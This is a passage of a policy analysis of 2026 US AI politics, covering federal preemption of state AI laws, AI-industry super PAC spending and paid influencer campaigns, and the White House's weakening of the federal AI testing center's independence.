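In 2026, some AI companies and investors gave money to super PACs that supported preemption, and xAI went to court, but others asked for federal regulation. Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. This was consistent with its request a year earlier that California accept compliance with federal or European standards. A company can favor binding rules and still want Congress to override state laws, since one strict law may be cheaper to follow than several.

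On September 29, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. But it is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord did not change state laws, but it has some value because a public promise is embarrassing to break. It also makes it harder for these companies to argue that outside audits are impractical. But a company is most likely to drop a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when a binding law would matter most.

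### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The main economic argument for preemption is that complying with differing state laws is expensive. In November 2025 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) found that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

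About $561 billion of the $600 billion, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The total therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption. If they slow it by half as much as CCIA assumes, and revenue changes in proportion, the $561 billion falls to about $280 billion. Some rules could speed up adoption by making customers trust AI more. The $561 billion is also a forecast of government revenue, so it doesn't measure the harm that state laws might prevent.

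CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. These numbers overstate the burden on any one company, because a law on political deepfakes doesn't affect a firm that makes hiring software. Developers of frontier models face frontier safety laws in only three states, and Bullock describes those laws' transparency requirements as substantially identical.

The argument is stronger for ordinary products. Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, cited states that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He warned at a debate, covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), that small businesses might withdraw from some states. That is plausible. If 20 states each required different paperwork that cost $50,000 to prepare, the total of $1 million would be 0.2%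 of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year, but half the revenue of one earning $2 million.

But this is a reason to exempt small companies or standardize the rules for ordinary products, not to override SB 53, which mostly burdens very large developers. The executive order says state laws especially burden startups, yet the White House opposed Utah's bill, whose heaviest duties would have fallen on companies earning at least $500 million a year.

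### Competition with China

Trump wrote in the executive order that the United States is in a race with its adversaries, and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. The Justice Department repeated the point when it joined the Colorado case. The concern is reasonable in principle, because if a hostile government gained a decisive lead in AI, Americans could face dangers that no state safety law would prevent.

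However, the argument works only if state laws slow American developers enough to matter. A rule that held back every new model for a year might do so, but publishing a safety plan and reporting serious incidents costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Several leading companies published such plans before any state required them. The argument also supports light regulation in general rather than federal rules over state ones, since a burdensome law from Congress would slow the same companies just as much. Officials made a similar case in 1998, when they warned that questions about derivatives would drive the business to London.

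The administration's other decisions make the argument less convincing. In December 2025, the month of the executive order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. Advanced chips probably matter more to a Chinese developer than a reporting requirement in California does.

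In June the administration also used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. According to Bullock, this effectively forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The restriction may have been justified, but it interfered with a leading American developer far more than the state transparency laws had. The administration evidently accepts that some dangers justify slowing a company down.

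### What the states want

States reply that they have acted because Congress has not. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy," which can try different rules and show Congress which ones work. This has already happened at least once, since some of the transparency provisions in the Great American AI Act were taken almost word for word from SB 53. Public opinion also favors more regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

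States are less well equipped than the federal government to supervise frontier developers. Bullock points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a very general safety plan, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois requires outside audits, but developers pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. The law gives no state agency explicit power to write detailed rules against this. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards, and build expertise that would be hard to acquire during a crisis.

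Many state officials accept this division of work. On November 22, 2026, the National Governors Association reached a bipartisan position favoring a national framework. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the governors want the federal government to oversee risks of national and international scope, while states keep authority to govern uses of AI in areas they already oversee. Fiefia also thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July version of the FRONTIER Act divided the work in roughly this way, so the governors were closer to Obernolte's position than one might expect from the long fight over preemption.

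A compromise will probably take time. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in January 2027, short of the 60 they usually need to end debate, and Trump could veto a bill he considers too strict. Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. Until one passes, overriding the states' frontier safety laws would leave the developers they cover without equivalent federal duties.

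## Leading the Future, its election spending and paid influencers, 2025–2026

In August 2025, the month after the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, technology investors and executives launched Leading the Future to influence who sat in Congress. It is a network of super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The network wanted a single, light set of federal rules for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had led the push for a state AI law.

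Bores lost his race for Congress in June 2026, and most of the candidates the network supported won in November. Neither result shows much about the network's influence, because the man who beat Bores had backed the same law and many of the November winners were running in safe seats. A nonprofit affiliated with the network also paid influencers to promote American AI, and some of them did not tell viewers who was paying.

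### Two networks and their donors

Leading the Future passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. The network's two leaders are the Republican consultant Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, is a dark-money group, meaning it can pay for political messages without naming its donors. It opposes state AI rules and urged Congress to adopt the White House's March 2026 framework, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

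OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, were the biggest named donors to Leading the Future, giving $25 million together. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025. These figures come from HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept.

The network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main committee had reported only $50.3 million to the Federal Election Commission. By April 2026 it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit describes this sum as committed, and donors can back out of commitments. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. Ron Conway, the only named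 Democrat among the donors, said in October that he would not give again.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. It too has a nonprofit, Public First Action, and separate super PACs for each party. Public First Action is also a dark-money group that does not name its donors, although Anthropic announced that it had given $20 million. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action had raised by mid-2026. Outsiders cannot verify that share, which would be $40 million, twice what Anthropic has announced.

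In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a Public First spokesman said Anthropic's $20 million was only for educating the public about AI policy. But if the group would have spent some of its other money on education anyway, Anthropic's gift frees that money for elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action gave nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave another $1 million to a Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI contributed more than $2 million.

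Both networks therefore depend on people who make money from AI. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the rules, since it already publishes safety plans and might gain if the law required its competitors to do the same.

### The crypto model

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, for which Vlasto is also a spokesman. Fairshake spent $131 million on 71 congressional races in the 2024 elections, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group critical of the industry. Fairshake used separate committees for each party. It usually spent in the primary of the party likely to win the seat, and often supported candidates who were already ahead.

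Fairshake also punished opponents. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (2026) reports that it spent $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter, a Senate candidate in California, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. The following year, Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies usually tied to the dollar.

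The money may not have decided any of those races. Brown was a Democrat in a state that Trump won easily, and a pro-Israel group spent far more against Bowman than Fairshake did. But the threat can still work if other politicians believe the money was decisive.

This method is attractive because it is cheap. Spending $8 million in each of the 435 House districts would cost about $3.5 billion. Spending $8 million in one race that every member of Congress hears about works out to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members who might take it as a warning.

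Suppose a legislator thinks that leading an AI safety bill brings a 10% chance of such an attack, and that an attack would raise the chance of defeat by 10 percentage points. The bill then adds only one percentage point to the risk of defeat. But if voters give no credit for avoided harm, the legislator gains no electoral benefit to offset that risk and may leave the bill to somebody else. Among the channels of influence that Wei and colleagues describe, this is an incentive, and it can affect officials who never receive money or meet a lobbyist.

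Deterrence is also very hard to measure, because election filings show spending against candidates, but there is no record when a legislator quietly decides not to write a bill.

### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. Bores sponsored it in the state assembly, and the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed for changes that weakened the reporting requirements and brought the law closer to California's. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul signed the law in December.

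Leading the Future began its campaign against Bores in November, when he was running in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. Shortly after the first advertisements, which cost $118,350, Transformer reported that Hochul was considering weakening the bill. No published evidence connects her decision to the advertisements, and companies were already lobbying her directly.

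The network later said it supported the amended law, but CNBC reports that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. The network spent most of the roughly $8 million after Hochul signed the weaker law, so the money can't have been meant to change that law. The spending makes more sense as an attempt to keep Bores out of Congress, or as a warning to others.

Public First spent a larger sum defending him. NDTV Profit puts the amount at $15 million, while HR NEWS cites a tally of $13.2 million based on election filings. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19 million from all the super PACs on his side.

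On June 23, Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39.1% to 35%. Lasher was the favorite, with endorsements from Hochul and retiring congressman Jerry Nadler. A super PAC backed by former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. These advantages could explain the four-point margin without any help from Leading the Future.

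The attacks may have helped Bores. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was nowhere near the lead when the network targeted him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of California's SB 1047, said that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him close to winning. But Calvin was on Bores's side of the dispute, and his account leaves out the millions that Public First spent. The attacks attracted that money, so nobody can separate the effects of the two.

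The campaign failed to keep supporters of AI regulation out of Congress. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centers. On election night he told both groups of AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

It is less clear whether the campaign against Bores will deter other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future showed that it would attack a legislator who pushed for AI rules without the industry's agreement, while Public First showed that it would spend heavily to protect one. A legislator watching the race could reasonably conclude that sponsoring a safety bill brings in more money than it costs. But Bores lost, and most people will remember that more easily than the spending totals.

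### What the advertisements said

The first advertisement against Bores focused on his wish to regulate AI at the state level (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*), so voters who saw it could at least tell what the dispute was about.

Many other advertisements avoided the subject. The network's first Texas advertisement praised Chris Gober, a Republican lawyer, as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned only "American technology investment." In Illinois, AI and cryptocurrency groups told Democratic voters that their candidates would fight the Trump administration, according to AP's *Cryptocurrency and AI industries tested their influence in Illinois* (2026). Few of those voters would have guessed that Andreessen, one of the network's main donors, strongly supports Trump's AI policy.

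The names of Public First's committees were no clearer. The Texas Tribune (2026) gave two of them, Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC, as its examples of AI-linked groups with generic names. In one Illinois primary, Think Big spent more than $1 million to support former congressman Jesse Jackson Jr., while Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about $1 million against him.

Super PACs must name their donors in public filings, so these advertisements did not obstruct policy by hiding their funding. A voter who looked up American Mission could trace its funding to Leading the Future, and then to Brockman and Andreessen. Few voters do this, and the advertisements, which did not mention AI, gave them no reason to. That omission also weakens any claim that the winners have a mandate for light regulation, since their supporters may not have known that AI was an issue in the race.

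### The November results

The table compares the two networks. Its spending figures and results come from a syndicated report that NDTV Profit published shortly after the November 3 election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | One light federal framework in place of differing state laws | Stricter rules, with state laws left in force unless Congress passes a comprehensive one |
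| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Bores | About $8 million against | About $15 million for |

The winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law. They will bring experience of writing AI laws to Congress, so the group's success is more substantial than it looks from the number of seats, although both might have won without its help.

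Leading the Future lost most of its close races. The worst defeat was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and a closely linked committee, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham there, a Republican who lost to a Democrat. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes Carson's conclusion that her defeat proves "being pro-data center can’t help you." One race can't prove this, especially since Democrats won across the country that day and Republicans with no connection to the AI industry lost too.

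### Why the win rate says little

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of their 48 races, about 85%, but in the general election the network mostly backed candidates in safe seats. If 40 of the 48 candidates had each had a 95% chance of winning and the other eight an even chance, an average of 42 would have won (38 from the first group and four from the second), even if the network's money had no effect.

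Public First's lower win rate is equally uninformative, because winning 10 of 17 would be an excellent result for long shots and a poor one for incumbents. Judging either network requires an estimate of how its candidates would have done without its help, and neither has published one.

Research on campaigns gives some idea of where the money could have mattered. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments. Typically, a campaign contacted some randomly chosen voters but not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted or planned to vote. The best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero, since most voters already know which party they support and a leaflet or visit doesn't change their minds.

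Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries. All the candidates in a primary belong to the same party, so voters can't choose by party and often know little else about them. Few of the experiments tested television advertising, which takes much of a super PAC's budget. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared television advertising with election results and did find small effects in general elections, which were larger in races for Congress than in races for president.

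Political spending also faces less competition in primaries, because the parties' own super PACs rarely spend much there, as Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026) notes. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress. A modest sum in such a primary could therefore buy more influence than a much larger sum in a close general election.

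According to The Intercept's analysis, both networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. Fox News reports that Leading the Future supported three candidates in Republican primaries for reliably Republican House seats. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates it had supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs.

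Even the primary record is hard to interpret. Kovacevich says that AI groups usually support incumbents, who rarely lose. The best evidence of influence would come from open seats with several little-known candidates. The Manhattan race fit that description, but the two networks spent on opposing sides.

A victory also doesn't guarantee that the winner will act as the donors hope. American Mission's network spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and then endorsed state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, spoke after the election about preserving American innovation. But the network looks for candidates who already agree with it, so his statement isn't evidence that the money changed his mind.

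### Paid messages about China

Build American AI used a different method, with weaker disclosure. In 2026, WIRED reported that it was funding a two-phase social media campaign. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* describes the first phase, in which popular accounts mixed praise for American AI with ordinary posts about family routines or personal productivity. The second phase focused on China as a threat to American jobs, privacy and security.

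Marketing agencies offered $5,000 for a TikTok video in the campaign's second phase, according to The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of WIRED's findings. In a suggested script, the speaker says she has just learned how hard China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and worries that China might get her children's personal data. Some creators refused because they did not want to turn their accounts into political advertising.

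WIRED's evidence is fairly direct, because it came from a marketing agency employee and from creators who had received offers. One post from the first phase, by an account with 1.4 million followers, was labeled as an ad but did not name the sponsor. The Insider later found that someone had edited the post to mention Build American AI.

OpenAI told WIRED that it had no corporate connection with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had not given either group money or other support. Palantir, a software company whose co-founder Joe Lonsdale has donated to the network, also denied funding them. Brockman's gifts were his own, so OpenAI's denial is consistent with the election filings, and it is inaccurate to call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", as some people do.

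The problem with the script is that it disguised a message from a group linked to AI investors as the speaker's own discovery, which is stronger evidence of bad faith than an undisclosed donation. The group is entitled to argue that Chinese progress in AI threatens the United States, and many people sincerely believe it does.

### The Midas Project's investigation

On November 16, 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for more accountability from AI companies, published evidence of a larger operation on the social network X. In *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in the group's Model Republic, Philip Dowdell concluded that more than 80 accounts had probably been paid to promote articles related to AI. He found at least two dozen such campaigns over more than a year. Some of the articles defended sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to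 China, which the Trump administration had approved in December 2025. Others attacked "AI doomers," a dismissive name for people who warn of catastrophic risks, or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke."

Dowdell traced the links in the posts and found that they usually sent readers through an intermediate address, mycreator.studio, before the article. The address included a code for the influencer and the campaign, which would let somebody count the clicks each influencer produced. Many links also had a tag naming "urban_legend" as the source of the visit. In a 2023 version of its contract, the marketing company Urban Legend promised influencers a fee for results such as clicks and sign-ups. Dowdell found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of them about subjects other than AI.

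The tags and the contract are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but the evidence of payment is less direct. Dowdell did not publish invoices or bank records for the AI posts, and inferred payment from how the company normally works. An influencer might have shared an article without being paid because they agreed with it, but that is unlikely to explain why dozens of accounts used the same tracking system.

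The largest gap in the evidence is who the clients were. One post was labeled an advertisement and named Build American AI, and several campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to Trump's AI adviser David Sacks. The rest had no identifiable sponsor. Urban Legend works for many clients whose aims sometimes conflict, and three of the articles were cautious about AI. Brockman's allies are also unlikely to have paid for everything, given the attacks on OpenAI.

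Radauskas (2026), in *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics*, says that there is no conclusive link between the paid posts and Nvidia. The company stood to gain from the sales, but the officials who had approved them also had a motive, because they wanted public support for an unpopular decision. The timing is consistent with either sponsor, since TechRadar's *Influencers were paid to back Donald Trump's Nvidia AI chip export* notes that numerous posts appeared within two weeks of the approval, while some Republican lawmakers were objecting to it.

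Urban Legend declined to comment. Radauskas adds that the company changed its redirects after the Midas Project contacted it, which may make similar campaigns harder to trace.

The Midas Project has a stake in the matter and was among the nonprofits OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. But readers can check its claims about the links, because the posts were public and it released its data. Its estimate of who received money is harder to check. The accounts had about 14 million followers combined, but this overstates the audience because many people follow several of the accounts and nobody sees every post. There is no evidence yet that the campaigns changed public opinion or any official's decision.

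### What voters thought of AI

If the spending and paid posts were meant to make Americans more comfortable with AI, they failed. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters said that the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. In NBC's Election Day exit poll, two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good. The questions differed, so the figures do not measure a trend exactly. A backlash against data centers and a series of cyberattacks that used AI had also given people new reasons to worry.

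It is less clear that voters cared enough to change their votes. Exit polling cited in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* found that 56% called AI and data centers "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. But earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people. People readily agree that an issue matters when a pollster asks about it alone, and the exit poll combined AI with data centers, which can affect electricity bills. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, but a voter who opposes one nearby may have no opinion about incident reports from frontier developers.

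Public opinion still matters for deterrence. Piper argued that Fairshake's method worked because most voters weren't paying attention to cryptocurrency, and that it would fail for AI because they cared much more about it. Bores lost the day after she published this. His defeat doesn't refute her argument, because the winner supported the same law, but her headline had already called the super PAC a "spectacular failure."

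Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah after he criticized AI money supports her argument, as does the behavior of the Democrats who campaigned against technology companies in November. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated report published by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's spending. That is plausible for a famous dispute. But a donor's threat could still work on a technical amendment that few voters will ever hear of, because a legislator has less reason to fear them.

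### The network's case for one framework

Leading the Future denies that it opposes regulation. Vlasto told CNBC that the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework," and that Congress should act soon because companies are adopting AI quickly. He cited the network's support for the amended RAISE Act as proof that it doesn't reject every state law.

His position is more consistent than it looks. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so a New York law that resembles California's adds little to its costs, while the original bill would have added more. Someone who mainly wants consistent rules across states could therefore oppose Bores for seeking stricter rules in New York and still accept the law Hochul signed. The network also says it supports protections for children and privacy, and its donors have as much right to support candidates as Anthropic's employees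 do.

The word "consistent" leaves open how much a framework would require. AP describes Andreessen as an opponent of federal AI regulation, and the White House framework that Build American AI endorsed rejected any new federal body to write AI rules. If the network published the safety duties it would accept in exchange for overriding state laws, voters and legislators could judge whether it wanted one good standard or hardly any rules. Public First has been somewhat clearer about its terms, since Carson told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive law.

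After the election, the network's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate." Supporters of new rules will indeed need some Republicans, and a network with allies in both parties may be able to block or weaken a bill. But a law that overrides the states would normally need 60 votes too. If Congress does nothing, California's and New York's AI laws stay in force, so the network cannot get what it wants just by blocking bills.

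## The US AI testing center and the struggle over its independence

Officials can weaken oversight from inside the government by changing who runs an agency, what it may publish and whom it answers to. In 2026 the Trump administration did all three to the small Commerce Department unit that tests the most capable AI models. Between April and November the unit lost two directors and stopped publishing its findings, and its staff reportedly began to answer to the White House.

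The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026. Unlike the campaigns against state AI laws, the moves against the center did not come mainly from industry, and OpenAI asked the government to strengthen it.

### What the center can and cannot do

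The center belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Its staff test models, often before release, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They also look for hidden flaws in foreign models and help companies write voluntary standards.

This work is difficult, and the methods are still immature. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only that the booking is correct could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. The tester needs a record of every step to find it, and only the developer can provide that record for an unreleased model.

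The center has no power to demand such records or to block a model. It relies on agreements with companies. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not require anyone to publish test results and did not cover every leading developer. If the center found a serious danger, it could only warn the company and other parts of the government. The commerce secretary, not the center, holds the Commerce Department's stronger powers, such as the export controls it used in June 2026 to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 model.

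The center's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If a qualified tester costs $300,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would pay for about 33 testers, with nothing left for computing.

The center also has little legal protection. It grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump rescinded on his first day back in office, so the center survived because the new administration chose to keep it.

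### The first renaming

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed the word "safety" from the center's name in June 2025. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He also promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," although the standards were voluntary.

The renaming changed the center's work less than Lutnick's statement suggested. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed largely the same, including voluntary agreements and tests for dangerous abilities. But Lutnick also wanted it to "enhance" American innovation. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* adds that the center was to resist what the administration saw as excessive foreign regulation. It is awkward for one office to promote an industry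 and also look for faults in its products.

The center has been renamed and has lost staff. The Associated Press doesn't report how many people left or why, so the departures are weak evidence of a deliberate attempt to shrink the center.

### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the center. The White House asked him to resign after four days. The Washington Post reported that the White House had only then realized he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted Anthropic because the company would not loosen its limits on using its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.

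Officials could reasonably object that Burns would have been testing models from his former employer and its competitors. But they could have raised this before hiring him, or kept him out of decisions about Anthropic. Most people who understand these models have worked for a company that builds them. Excluding them all would worsen the shortage of expertise, and the aviation regulators who oversee Boeing face a similar shortage.

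Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office in Trump's first term, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The Commerce Department said it could name a permanent director within weeks, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. In November the center still had no permanent director, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was also running the center.

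Having a part-time leader does more harm at the center than it would at an agency with legal powers. The center depends on companies' trust for access to their models, and a company is less likely to make promises to an acting head who may soon leave. Burns's removal may also have made later directors more careful about displeasing the White House, though no published evidence shows this.

### The executive order of June 2026

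By the spring of 2026, models such as Anthropic's Mythos had become good enough at hacking to alarm security officials. The administration drafted an order on testing them, but Trump called off the first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

He signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary scheme in which a developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory license or permit.

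Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called President Trump's AI order a "watered-down" version of a draft that would have required more of companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the only change was a shorter deadline for one task, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). People outside the government cannot tell who is right without seeing the draft.

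The order also moved authority away from the center, which it never mentions. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order requires officials to consult NIST about the overall scheme but does not list it among those to consult on which models are covered.

The NSA is a sensible choice for judging models' hacking ability, because it knows the subject well and can use secret intelligence. But the definition covers only hacking, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

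Officials finished the detailed rules for the scheme by August 1 and kept them secret. CBS News reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say that one had taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive."

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but argues that the government could publish the threshold for review while keeping its methods classified. Export controls on encryption worked this way for decades, with public limits on key length. A public threshold would let a company work out whether a rule applied to it and let outsiders see whether officials treated competitors alike.

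The scheme may also be less voluntary than it is on paper. De Mooy suggests that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them, citing the 19 days when the export controls made Anthropic's newest models unavailable. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. If so, the scheme has weaknesses of both voluntary and licensing systems, because a company can lawfully refuse a review and officials can pressure a cooperating company without giving public reasons.

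### Gold Eagle

The same order created a clearinghouse for reports of flaws in ordinary software, which the White House launched as Gold Eagle on July 14. AI models can find such flaws in large numbers, and several companies may report the same one. Gold Eagle collects the reports, removes duplicates, checks the findings and ranks them by urgency. It then passes selected findings to an existing service at Carnegie Mellon University, where the finder and the software's maker can arrange a fix, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

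Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. At its launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) pointed out. The Treasury, which leads it, had not specifically requested funding for it in the 2027 budget.

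The center's absence from Gold Eagle is weak evidence that the administration had pushed it aside, though NDTV interprets it that way. Gold Eagle collects flaws in other people's software, which is a different job from testing AI models. A presidential memorandum of June 5 is stronger evidence, because its section on AI threats names security officials but omits the center, whose work includes assessing those threats.

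### The end of public reports

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article the Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In May, the White House had also told the center to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and xAI.

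The center continued to test models and share results within the government, but Congress, the states, outside researchers and the public lost access to that information. In the worked example, if the center measured the yearly risk at 2% but told only the White House, a state legislator might have only the industry's figure of 1% and would then reject the rule.

Security may justify removing technical details from the center's reports, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers, but it is a poor reason to withhold every report. The center's earlier publications included assessments of Chinese models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and withholding assessments like these would hardly protect American secrets. A short pause while agencies agree on what to release is normal, but the rules for the new scheme were ready by August. Members of Congress had begun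 asking that month why the center was not publishing, and in November it still was not.

In 1924 the Ethyl Corporation obtained a veto over government research on leaded gasoline. Officials ordered the AI testing center to stop publishing its results, and no company is known to have asked for this. In both cases, outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are good or bad. Halting all publication is still less misleading than releasing only the favorable reports, which would make the tested models look safer than they are.

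### Staff who answer to the White House

In September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and the center's name changed again. He thought AI had a branding problem, according to *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The new name had no obvious effect on the center's testing.

In October, he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and report directly to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, led it.

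A week later, The Information reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center, so the White House had gained influence with the agreement of the department that was supposed to run the center.

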